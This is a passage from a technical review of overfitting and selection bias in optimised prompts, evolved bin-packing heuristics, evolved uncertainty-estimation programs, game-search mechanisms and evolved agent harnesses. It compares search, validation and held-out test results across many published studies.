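| MMLU subjects | 10 | 7.9 − 5.0 = 2.9 | 2.6 |
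| Other benchmarks | 7 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| All | 17 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

The MMLU prompts gained 2.9 points on the tuning questions, compared with an average of 7.9 for all 17 prompts. Across all 17, the test gain was 66% of the tuning gain. The paper's text also gives 61%, but its table supports 66%.

The MMLU row averages two opposite patterns, which makes transfer look nearly perfect. The six prompts for GPT-4o mini gained 5.5 points in tuning and 2.0 on the test. The four for GPT-4.1 mini lost 1.0 point in tuning and gained 3.5 on the test. Swings of this size are unsurprising because, with 25 selection questions per subject, a single answer changes the score by four points.

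Two GPT-4.1 mini prompts account for most of the test gain on the other benchmarks. One gained 26.3 points on PUPA, and the other gained 23.8 on IFBench, where 12 answers became right and two became wrong. The remaining five prompts gained an average of 13.5 points in tuning but only 2.4 on the test. Leaving out the two best results necessarily lowers the average, but a user who runs one search should expect something more like a random pick from these mixed results than like their mean.

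Tuning and test results differed most on the hearsay task. For GPT-4.1 mini, a six-step legal procedure raised tuning accuracy from 76% to 96%. On 49 test questions, it fixed seven answers and broke six, a net gain of one. Mitra and Mahmud later ran ten more searches on this task with GPT-4o mini, all continuing from the same first rewrite. In half of them, the proposer received a report on which answers its last edit had changed. Tuning accuracy rose in both groups, but test accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it.

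Rerunning the same prompt on IFBench changed one of 42 answers, while running an edited prompt changed ten. Most of those ten changes probably came from the edits rather than from randomness in the model.

### What overfitting looks like in a prompt

An overfitted prompt tends to grow longer, collect rules that apply to few questions and repeat cases from the search set. The GEPA prompt for AIME that Li and colleagues print has all these features. After some general advice, it lists nine numbered topics, several of which restate particular problems along with their answers. One entry gives 928 as the number of valid ways to colour the corners of a 12-sided polygon, and another works through an equation with a total of 2022 to get 220. These entries are useless on a new exam unless the same problem comes up again. GEPA's prompts still beat the starting prompt by 4.7 points on average, so copied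 cases don't necessarily cancel the benefit of the rest of the prompt.

Mitra and Mahmud checked their prompts for copying by looking for any run of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark files. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none. The other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false answer options. The check misses paraphrases, so an entry like the one about the polygon could pass it. To prevent paraphrasing, they relied on warning the proposer, in its instructions, that retelling a case with new names still counts as copying.

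They also measured the effect of showing the proposer the test questions. On 64 hearsay questions, an earlier version of the optimiser raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% without seeing the test questions, and to 95.3% when it used them as feedback. A prompt can evidently hold enough information about 64 short cases for a model to answer nearly all of them.

### TextReg: penalising long prompts and narrow rules

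Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to prevent this kind of growth during the search. Their concern is a prompt that works on new questions from the same source but fails on harder or related tasks. If $L_{\text{train}}(p)$ is the average loss of prompt $p$ on the training examples and $L_{D'}(p)$ is its loss on a different distribution $D'$, the gap is

$$\Delta(p; D') = L_{D'}(p) - L_{\text{train}}(p).$$

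They define prompt distributional overfitting as optimisation that lowers the training loss while the gap between training and shifted loss increases. This definition is broad enough to include a search that cuts errors by ten points on the training task and by four on the shifted task, even though the new prompt is better on both.

The quantity they want to keep small is

$$I(p) = |p| \times \big(1 - \bar{s}(p)\big),$$

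where $|p|$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average relevance of its rules to the inputs, from 0 to 1. In a counting task, a rule to list every item first is relevant to all questions, while a rule that tomatoes are vegetables is relevant to very few. A 200-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.9 scores 20, and a 600-token prompt with an average of 0.5 scores 300.

In principle, the search minimises the training loss plus a multiple of $I(p)$. In practice, nobody can measure relevance exactly, so TextReg never calculates $I(p)$ and uses a language model's judgement instead. A round works as follows:

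1. The model Qwen2.5-7B answers a small batch of training questions, and GPT-4o writes criticisms of the prompt.
2. GPT-4o sorts the criticisms into general rules, patches for single cases and matters of style. To help it judge, it sees the batch and a list of rules from earlier rounds, with a count of how often each has recurred. It keeps only the general rules and words them concisely.
3. TextReg compares the current prompt with the previous one. If the length has grown by more than a set percentage, GPT-4o writes an instruction to compress the prompt. If GPT-4o judges that the rules have become narrower, it writes an instruction to generalise or remove them.
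4. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt. The corrections from step 2 take priority, and the instructions from step 3 affect only how it expresses them.

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. The puzzles involve either working out the order of objects from clues or tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. They also tuned prompts on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tested them on two other arithmetic sets, SVAMP and MultiArith. The comparison includes a fixed prompt for step-by-step reasoning and two optimisers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, which rewrite prompts from written criticism without a penalty. Each optimiser ran four times per task. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four small open models tested.

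| Shifted task | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

TextReg beats TextGrad by an average of 5.5 points and REVOLVE by 3.8. The paper's headline gains of 11.8 and 16.5 points are its best results for a single model and task. The fixed prompt is a stronger baseline, because it beats both unpenalised optimisers on four of the six tasks. TextReg beats the fixed prompt by about 12 points on the swap puzzles and about 2 on the ordering puzzles, and matches it on arithmetic.

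The results support using the penalty in practice, but they don't establish that overfitting caused the other optimisers' losses. The main comparison omits scores on the original three-object tasks, so a TextGrad prompt that was poor everywhere would look the same as one that had overfitted. The model also changed between tuning and testing, and some rules may have suited Qwen2.5-7B better than the models used for testing.

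### An agent that began removing rules

In ReASearch, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of tools instead of a fixed search procedure, and let it decide which questions to run, when to validate a prompt and when to return to an earlier version. The agent could read full transcripts for the search questions but received only the overall accuracy for the selection questions. It also kept a file of lessons, which stayed available when the system condensed the agent's conversation history.

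On AIME, the agent added mathematical tips to the prompt, and accuracy on the 45 search questions rose from 60% to 66.7%. Accuracy on the 45 selection questions, each run five times, fell from 51.1% to 50.2%, a difference of two answers out of 225. In response, the agent recorded that domain-specific additions hurt validation accuracy even when they help in training, and it spent the rest of the run removing text from the prompt. Other expanded prompts scored 48.9% and 45.8% on the selection questions, which is somewhat stronger evidence for that conclusion.

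At the end, the agent wrote a new prompt that combined parts of its best prompt on the search questions with some fixes, and submitted it without validating it. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the test, and the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than validation scores. However, the test was five passes over 30 questions, and the new prompt got 78 of the 150 answers right against 74. That difference is less than one question per pass, which is too small to support their conclusion. The optimised prompt they print still contains a narrow rule about polynomials that take the same value at two points.

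On HotpotQA, shortening the prompt cut validation accuracy from 66% to 57%, and the agent concluded that its detailed four-step procedure was essential. Every rule it added to its best prompt, which had scored 68%, also lowered the score, usually by one to three points. These small drops are hard to interpret because the leading prompt's score fell by 4.2 points when the agent reran it on the same 500 questions. Selection bias also means that equally good variants will tend to score below the leader.

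On the HotpotQA test, ReASearch averaged 67.6%, GEPA 65.8% and the starting prompt 63.0%. These results are firmer evidence that tuned prompts carry over to new questions than the AIME result is, because they come from 1,000 test questions and three searches per method.

Work on prompts for image questions also suggests that length alone is a poor sign of overfitting. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser whose proposer looks at the images the model got wrong and summarises the recurring mistakes. It had the smallest average gap between validation and test accuracy of the six optimisers they compared, even though its prompts averaged about 205 tokens, slightly more than those from TextGrad and REVOLVE. The researchers attribute the small gap to the summarising step, which turns many failures into a few general checks.

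### Dividing a small set of examples

The documentation for GEPA and for DSPy gives different advice on splitting the examples left after setting aside a test set. For fewer than 200 examples, GEPA recommends the equal split described earlier. DSPy recommends the smallest selection set that still matches the intended use, with everything else in the search set, on the grounds that a smaller selection set leaves more of the budget for new prompts.

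The two rules conflict less for very small collections. With 70 examples, GEPA's equal split puts 35 in the selection set, and DSPy's software suggests reducing that set only when it has more than 35. With 100 examples, GEPA's rule puts 50 in the set, and DSPy's would put fewer.

In the ticket example, suppose the company can make 1,000 runs and every rewrite passes its minibatch check. With 50 selection tickets, each rewrite takes 56 runs, so the company can try about 17. With 20 selection tickets, each takes 26 runs, so it can try about 37. If all the prompts have a true accuracy of 60%, the winner will score about 72% on the larger set and about 82% on the smaller one. The smaller set allows about twice as many rewrites but makes it much harder to tell which is best. DSPy's advice therefore makes most sense when examples are plentiful and runs are expensive, and less sense for a company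 with 100 labelled tickets and a cheap model.

The experiments described here mostly used equal splits: 45 and 45 for AIME in ReASearch, 25 and 25 for each MMLU subject, and 150 and 150 for the image questions. None of them compared different splits, so the argument for either rule depends on this kind of arithmetic.

There is slightly more evidence on what the proposer should see. When Li and colleagues let their agent read individual validation results on AIME, test accuracy fell from 52% to about 50%. They call this clear overfitting, but the difference is about three answers in 150 attempts. Hiding the results is still safer, since it has no drawback.

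## Evolved algorithms and heuristics on unseen instances

An evolved program, like an optimised prompt, usually has to handle cases that were not used in the search. It should be easier to test than a prompt, because a computer can quickly generate thousands of new problem instances. But researchers first tested the best-known evolved heuristics on sets of only 5 to 20 instances, nearly all of them similar to the ones used in the search. Later tests on thousands of more varied instances gave much less favourable results.

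### Packing items as they arrive

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time. A program must place each one in a bin of fixed capacity before it sees the next, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. People usually use heuristics, quick rules that give good but not always optimal answers. First fit places each item in the earliest-opened bin with enough room, while best fit chooses the fullest bin that still has room for it.

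FunSearch kept the rest of the program fixed and let the language model write only a scoring function. The function scores every bin based on the item's size and the space left in the bins, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Best fit is the special case in which the score is the item's size minus the bin's remaining space.

The FunSearch team evolved separate rules for two distributions of item sizes. In the first, sizes are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that the search scored candidates on 20 instances of 120 items each. In the second, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve centred near 40, and each bin holds 100. That search used five instances of 5,000 items each.

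*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) used five instances of the same Weibull type. Its system, EoH, keeps a short description of each rule's idea alongside its code, and the language model rewrites both. A candidate's score is the average of $L/n$ over the five instances, where $n$ is the number of bins it used and $L$ is a lower bound on the number any packing would need. EoH made about 2,000 requests to GPT-3.5, compared with around a million requests for FunSearch. Both systems used models that are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the rules are still useful examples because other researchers have studied them closely.

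### New draws, other sizes and other distributions

An instance can be unseen in three ways. It can be a new draw with the same number of items from the same distribution. It can have a different size, such as 10,000 items instead of 5,000. Or it can come from a different distribution, with another pattern of item sizes or another bin capacity. Liu and colleagues tested all three. The table shows how far each rule exceeded the lower bound, averaged over five instances per row. The code-only rule comes from a simpler version of EoH that doesn't write descriptions.

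| Weibull instances | Best fit | FunSearch | EoH | Code-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draws: 5,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% | 3.23% |
| Larger: 10,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 24.55% |
| Smaller: 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% | 148.63% |
| Smaller, with capacity 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% | 150.89% |

The EoH rule performed almost as well on new draws as in the search. Its final search score of 0.993 corresponds to an excess of about 0.7%, and its excess on the new instances was 0.80%. The five search instances contain 25,000 items in total, so chance has little effect on the average, but they provide no information about other distributions.

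The code-only rule shows how misleading a test on new draws can be. It beat best fit at the size used in the search, but with 1,000 items it used about two and a half times as many bins as the lower bound. Liu and colleagues call this overfitting to the training distribution. The FunSearch rule also did worse than best fit when the instances were smaller and the capacity changed.

### Five evolved rules on 6,064 instances

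Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran a much broader test. They compared five evolved rules with five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch, two for uniform sizes and one for Weibull sizes. The others were the EoH and code-only rules. (The paper gives FunSearch's uniform training set as 20 instances in one place and 5 in another, but 20 agrees with Herrmann and Pallez.)

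Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. The largest dataset had 3,840 randomly generated instances, and others came from research on cutting stock and on hard packing problems. Most datasets were designed for packing with all items known in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items to create an arrival order. They left out two datasets whose distributions FunSearch had used in training and validation.

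Best fit had the lowest average excess, alone or tied, on 10 of the 12 datasets. An evolved rule beat it on the other two:

- One of FunSearch's uniform rules won on Scholl-1, a set of 720 instances with capacities from 100 to 150.
- The code-only rule won on a set of 29 Weibull instances with capacity 100 and a million items each.

Both datasets are fairly close to the instances used to evolve the winning rule. The first has bins of a similar capacity, and the second uses the same family of distributions. On the other datasets, the evolved rules tied for first at best. FunSearch's other uniform rule did so on one dataset, as did the code-only rule.

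FunSearch's Weibull rule did worst, with an excess of 113.21% across the benchmark, compared with 5.85% for best fit. It matched the best result on only one of the 6,064 instances. The EoH rule did not have the lowest average on any dataset. The results were similar when counted by instance. On the median dataset, best fit equalled or beat every other rule on 92% of instances, while the code-only rule did so on 50% and first fit on 18%.

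The code-only rule's good results are surprising, since it performed by far the worst in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Sim and colleagues note the reversal but don't explain it. The rule's last line excludes the bins with the most space, so its behaviour may depend on how the surrounding program lists empty bins. If so, the two papers may have tested slightly different heuristics.

Sim and colleagues also searched for item orders that suit only one rule. They found 100 instances for each of nine rules, all with item sizes between 20 and 100, the range in FunSearch's uniform training data. They then checked how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on the 800 instances made for the other rules. The FunSearch rule that won on Scholl-1 did so on 28% of them, and best fit on 12%. On the public datasets, counting only instances that each rule had not won, the FunSearch rule came within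 1% on 27% and best fit on 40%. The evolved rule therefore did better than best fit on unfamiliar orders of familiar sizes, but worse on unfamiliar sizes.

### Why the rules work

Herrmann and Pallez found that FunSearch's better-performing uniform rule, a list of thresholds, behaves simply. If placing the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the rule uses one of the tightest fits. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It never leaves between 8 and 21 units, because an empty bin is always available.

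Suppose one bin has 60 units left, another has 90, and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves 10 units, which no later item can use because the smallest size is 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin, which leaves 40 units that another item can fill and keeps the first bin open for an item that fits it better.

Waiting for a better match saves bins only if enough items are still to come. The evolved rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average with 500 items, but it used more than best fit with fewer than 90 items, even though the item sizes came from its training distribution.

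FunSearch's Weibull rule is much harder to read, partly because each bin's score depends on the score of the bin listed before it. To understand it, even experts in the field had to run it and compare its decisions, item by item, with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. The rule takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise, it usually acts like worst fit if the bin would have more than about 20 units left, and opens a new bin if not. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code, so reading the program would not have told a user when it was likely to fail.

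#### A simple rule with two numbers

Both FunSearch rules follow roughly the same principle, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a general rule with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

1. If the item would leave at most $a$ units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, apply first fit, best fit or worst fit to the bins that would have at least $b$ units left.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

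On the uniform distribution, the version with first fit, $a = 5$ and $b = 24$ used 2.71% fewer bins than best fit and 0.71% fewer than FunSearch's rule. On the Weibull distribution, the version with worst fit, $a = 1$ and $b = 21$ used 3.39% fewer bins than best fit, 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's rule and 0.15% fewer than EoH's. Herrmann and Pallez also changed the distributions and capacities, and the best version of their rule performed best every time. All their runs, including the choice of thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop.

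The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because Herrmann and Pallez apparently chose its thresholds using the same instances on which they report results. They say they chose them "separately for each problem instance". If that means a new pair of thresholds for every instance, rather than one pair per distribution, selection alone could produce margins as small as 0.12%. The safer conclusion is that a simple rule does about as well as the evolved ones. Herrmann and Pallez also admit that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

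The simple rule still depends on having many items and few small ones. If every item is smaller than $b$, the rule can leave almost $b$ units unused in each bin. With a capacity of 150 and $b = 24$, it could use up to 19% more bins than necessary.

The analysis also suggests why one FunSearch rule came second to best fit in Sim and colleagues' overall ranking. The rule uses fixed thresholds of 7 and 21. In a bin that holds 10,000 units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21 units free, so the rule behaves almost exactly like first fit. It probably did well on those datasets because the evolved part rarely affected placements.

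#### Tuning the constants

Sim and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to help. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they tuned each rule's constants on five instances from its original distribution. Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each new distribution, and their rule kept its advantage.

The tuning experiment shows that a search can make a good rule worse. Sim and colleagues gave a standard tuning program 5,000 evaluations to adjust the constants in FunSearch's threshold rule. The rule's excess rose on all four uniform test sets, and on one it went from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is worse than best fit's 4.94%. The tuning program may have fitted the constants too closely to its five tuning instances, or it may have failed to find good values. The scores on those five instances would distinguish these explanations,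 but the paper doesn't report them.

### Cloud policies and an unclear test set

Agrawal and colleagues used optimize_anything to evolve two programs for cloud computing. One was for CloudCast, the data-transfer task mentioned earlier, which involves several destinations and cloud providers. The other was for Can't Be Late, where the program decides when to run a job on spot machines, which are cheap but can disappear at any moment, and when to pay for reliable ones to meet a deadline. The CloudCast program cut costs by 40.2% relative to Dijkstra routing, a standard method for finding the cheapest path to each destination. The Can't Be Late program cut costs by 7.8%.

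These savings were most likely measured on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues describe only training and validation splits for the two tasks, whereas they report separate test scores for AIME and ARC-AGI. GEPA's blog labels the same percentages "test savings", but the CloudCast example in GEPA's *code optimization* guide passes a set named "test scenarios" to the search as the validation set. The reported run may have used different code, but if it followed the example, the "test" scenarios were used both to select the winner and to measure its savings.

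An appendix to the paper describes the validation set as used only to measure generalisation, which conflicts with the formal objective discussed earlier. Both percentages are best treated as selection scores until someone publishes results on scenarios that weren't used for selection.

The bias is probably a smaller concern for CloudCast. Its winning program replaced separate shortest paths with Steiner trees, which connect all the destinations through shared links. A change of method that saves 40% is unlikely to be mostly luck, unless the evaluator missed an error, as it did for another system's CloudCast program. The scheduling policy has a smaller gain and depends more on constants. For example, it changes its behaviour after spot machines have been unavailable for more than 10 or 20 checks in a row, and assumes they cost 30% as much as reliable ones. New scenarios with longer interruptions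 or different prices would be a good test of the policy.

### Detecting false claims with evolved formulas

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) tested evolved programs on data from several sources. The programs estimate how uncertain a language model is about a short factual claim, and a high score should mean the claim is likely to be false. They use internal signals from Llama 3.1 8B, mainly the probability it gives each token. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a random false claim gets a higher score than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

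The search scored candidate programs only on training data from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The researchers ran 20 searches with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 10 with Claude models. Most searches lasted 500 rounds, with two new programs per round. The researchers then used PopQA validation data to choose shortlists of 16 and 30 programs, picking the 16 partly by hand to avoid near-duplicates. They tested the shortlists on new PopQA claims and on eight other datasets.

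The best programs improved average ROC-AUC by up to 6.7% relative to the strongest hand-made method, which uses the probability of the whole text. They won by a statistically significant margin on six of the nine datasets and tied on one. But picking the best of 30 programs by test score brings back selection bias. Judging by the rounded results for each dataset, the top Claude program averaged about 0.75 and the middle-ranked one about 0.73. If the 6.7% refers to the top program's average, the middle program's gain was closer to 4.6%, still a real improvement on data from other sources.

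The programs transferred less well to selective prediction, a task in which a system declines to answer when it is most uncertain. Answers in this task can be much longer, and many are partly right. Several evolved programs did worse than the simple probability method. Of the five Claude programs tested, the best had ranked last of 30 on factual claims. New searches on training data from this task produced programs that roughly matched existing methods.

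#### Longer programs that still generalised

The search instructions set a limit of three features (quantities computed from the signals). gpt-oss-120b stayed within this limit, but the Claude models typically used 10 to 30 features, and their best program was a weighted sum of 36. The more complicated programs generalised better, even though added complexity can lead to overfitting.

Seleznyov and colleagues compared each program's line count with its ROC-AUC on new PopQA claims. Longer programs reliably did better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote them, but not when any of the other four models did, including the newer Opus 4.6. The comparison used only new claims from PopQA, so it doesn't show whether longer programs also do better on other datasets.

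The researchers conjecture that the model's prior knowledge, together with selection among whole programs, acts as a regulariser, discouraging the search from fitting noise. A model with prior knowledge of which signals tend to indicate uncertainty would propose sensible features and leave out most of the accidental ones. This conjecture fits the description-length argument, in which a program counts as short if a language model assigns it a high probability.

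Another result in the paper suggests that a special explanation may not be necessary. The researchers kept the features of two Claude programs but set the weights by logistic regression. With the 36 features, ROC-AUC on PopQA fell only from 0.86 in training to 0.84 on new claims, so ordinary fitting didn't overfit much either. On the eight other datasets, the regression weights averaged less than a point worse than the evolved weights for one program and less than a point better for the other. If prior knowledge helped, it probably did so through the choice of features. Giving the regression randomly generated features would test this.

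### Separating search from knowledge of each game

A program that must work on many kinds of problem can contain both general methods and facts about particular cases. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved the two separately. Their programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations and running more simulations of the promising ones.

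The mechanism, which is the same in every game, determines which moves to explore and how to combine the results. The knowledge part is specific to one game and suggests likely moves, estimates who is winning and, in games such as poker, estimates what the hidden cards might be. AlphaEvolve, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, evolved one population of mechanisms and a separate population of knowledge programs for each of 50 games.

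Li and colleagues give two reasons for the separation. If both parts evolve as one program, changes tend to exploit the quirks of particular games. It is also hard to tell which part deserves the credit, since a mediocre search can win with a good estimate of who is ahead. They therefore compared each mechanism $m$ with a standard one, PUCT, using the same knowledge. If $F$ is the average payoff and $U_{\max}$ the highest possible payoff, the main score is

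$$\frac{F(m) - F(\text{PUCT})}{U_{\max} - F(\text{PUCT})},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the maximum is 1 and PUCT averages 0.6, a mechanism that averages 0.7 scores 0.25. The system combines the scores by averaging only the middle half, so a mechanism can't succeed through a huge gain in one or two games.

The researchers ran the whole search five times and compared the winning mechanisms with 15 established ones, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. All mechanisms used the same knowledge within each game. For the held-out games, a language model wrote that knowledge from each game's rules. The table shows how often the evolved mechanism ranked above PUCT, with standard errors across the five runs.

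| Games | Number | Ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 50 | 65.2% ± 1.7 |
| Held-out, designed by people | 19 | 62.2% ± 3.7 |
| Held-out, generated by computer | 360 | 70.4% ± 1.1 |
| With neural networks as the knowledge | 17 | 52.9% ± 8.0 |

The advantage over PUCT carried over to new games with no clear loss. The 360 generated games are the strongest evidence, because there are many of them and the language model is unlikely to have read about them. Some rivals came closer than PUCT did. On the 19 held-out games, the evolved mechanism ranked above one rival, Score-Bounded, only 52.4% of the time, which is practically a tie. When neural networks supplied the knowledge, it only matched PUCT. The main experiments did not include a version that evolved both parts together, so they show that the shared mechanisms generalise but not how much separating the parts contributed.

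Poker-like games provide some evidence that knowledge is the more fragile part. Li and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against each program, a figure the search was not set up to minimise. The evolved mechanism alone lowered this figure in all three games tested. Replacing a standard method for guessing hidden information with the evolved one raised it from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The evolved method draws conclusions from an opponent's moves, and a perfect opponent can exploit that by playing deceptively.

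A good mechanism also can't make up for weak knowledge. The evolved programs lost nearly every game against specialised engines at medium or high strength. Against the engines' weakest settings, they scored 32–41% in Othello, but at most 10% in small-board Go and 7% in chess.

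## Evolved agent harnesses on unseen tasks

A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent. It writes the prompts, runs the commands the model outputs, stores notes and controls when the agent stops. A harness search can rewrite all of this, so it can change far more than a prompt search, but it also has more ways to produce misleading gains. The new harness may contain facts about the tasks used in the search, or it may score higher only because it makes more calls to the model. Published results on unseen tasks range from a gain of 57 points to no gain.

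### How a harness search works

*Meta-Harness* (2026) introduced one of the main methods. Its proposer is a coding agent with access to the code, scores and execution records of every harness tried so far. The agent chooses which records to read, whereas GEPA shows its proposer a few examples at a time. After the agent writes a new harness, the system runs and scores it and adds the results to the records. *HERO* (2026) ran Meta-Harness on four benchmarks and kept the original harness if no candidate beat it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness found a text-classification harness that was more accurate on average than a prompt with worked examples and used fewer tokens.

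In Agentic Harness Engineering, another 2026 method, a debugger agent reads the transcripts and reports why each task failed or succeeded. A second agent then edits the harness's prompts, tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's turns).

### The evolved ARC-AGI agent

The gain of 57 points is the optimize_anything result mentioned earlier. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Agrawal and colleagues began with a 10-line agent that made one call to Gemini 3 Flash. The same model served as the proposer. By the end, the agent had more than 300 lines and worked in four stages:

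1. It asks the model to find the pattern and state the rule.
2. It asks for a program that carries out the rule, then runs the program to check it.
3. If the check fails, it sends the program back for repair, up to twice.
4. If there is still no working program, it asks the model to predict the grid directly.

The evolved agent scored 93.5% on the selection puzzles and 89.5% on the test puzzles, compared with 32.5% for the seed on the test puzzles. The test percentages are consistent with a set of 200 puzzles, which would give the final score a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain. There is also reason to expect the design to work on new puzzles, because every puzzle comes with worked examples on which an agent can test a program without knowing the answer.

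The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better design from that of extra attempts. The seed made one call per puzzle, while the four stages can make about five. If each call had the same 32.5% chance on every puzzle, five calls would produce at least one right answer 86% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some puzzles are much harder than others. The seed also had no way to recognise a right answer. Running the seed five times per puzzle and taking a majority vote would have been a useful comparison. The search cost $144.70, all but $0.70 of it for running the agents.

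### Skills for one code repository

Agrawal and colleagues also evolved "skills", a file of advice that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The advice was for Bleve, an open-source search library, but much of it would suit many projects, such as running the tests early, narrowing down to the one that fails, and changing one behaviour at a time.

With the skills, the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 on Bleve tasks rose 19.0 points, from 79.3% to 98.3%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 5.2 points, from 94.8% to 100%. The paper's summary table gives the gain as 20.7 points, but that is Sonnet's final score minus Haiku's starting score. The time per task fell by 47%.

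The percentages are consistent with 58 attempts per model. If so, Haiku's failures fell from 12 to one, which is unlikely to be luck, and Sonnet's fell from three to none, which could be. The evidence that the skills transfer between models is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help. All the tasks came from one repository, Bleve, so the results are enough for a team that maintains it but provide little evidence about other projects.

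### Two criticisms of harness search

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, objected that researchers in earlier work, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, searched on the same benchmark tasks they used to report the final result. They also objected that these researchers didn't compare the search with trying each task several times. A search that runs five harnesses on every task makes five attempts at each, and an agent with an unchanged harness would also solve more tasks in five attempts than in one.

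The first objection doesn't apply to all of the earlier work. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists Meta-Harness as having tested its harnesses on held-out tasks and on other models.

#### The same number of attempts

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old software or repairing a database. The seed harness gave the model a shell and nothing else. They compared four ways of spending five attempts per task:

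- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts.
- **Sequential refinement** shows the agent a summary of its last attempt before it tries again.
- **Harness evolution** runs Agentic Harness Engineering, which revises one shared harness after each pass over all the tasks. The researchers turned off a component that fetches harnesses already tuned to the benchmark from elsewhere.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task.

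In one setting, the methods had no access to the unit tests that grade each task, so the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, the methods could use the tests as feedback and to pick a successful attempt. The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each.

| Method | Final answer correct, no tests | At least one of five attempts correct, with tests |
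|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the seed | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both settings. Doubling the budget to ten attempts, which was done only for Claude Opus 4.6, made little difference. With tests available, harness scaling moved into first place with 94.4%, ahead of sequential refinement with 93.1%. The researchers consider this difference to be within the variation between runs.

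Wang and colleagues also report single-attempt scores in the setting with tests, 69.7% for harness evolution and 82.0% for parallel sampling. These scores overstate the difference, because the tests had already picked out a successful attempt for parallel sampling, making its single-attempt score the same as its five-attempt score. It is fairer to compare the five-attempt scores of 79.0% and 82.0%, which differ by two or three tasks.

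Equal budgets also hide a difference in how much compute the two approaches use on future tasks. Someone who relies on five attempts must run all five on every task and needs a way to choose among them, while an evolved harness takes one attempt per task after a single search. With enough future tasks, even a modest improvement could justify the compute used in the search, so the case for harness evolution depends on whether the harness works on tasks it hasn't seen.

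#### The held-out test

Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into a search set of 45, a selection set of 10 and a test set of 34. The evolved harness scored 64.5% on the test tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, up 1.2 points. The score stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4 and fell 1.4 points to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

However, 34 tasks are too few to reliably detect a gain of a few points. If every attempt were an independent draw at the average success rate, the measured difference between two harnesses would have a standard deviation of about 8 points for one model and 5 for the average of three. Real attempts vary less, because agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. Even with half as much noise, the experiment could easily miss a true gain of three or four points. It does rule out a gain as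 large as the ARC-AGI result.

The selection set was even smaller, at 10 tasks. Suppose one of five harnesses is 5 points better than the others, and each harness attempts each of the 10 tasks once. If the scores are independent, the best harness comes first a little more than one time in four, compared with one in five for a random pick. So the search may have produced a better harness and failed to select it.

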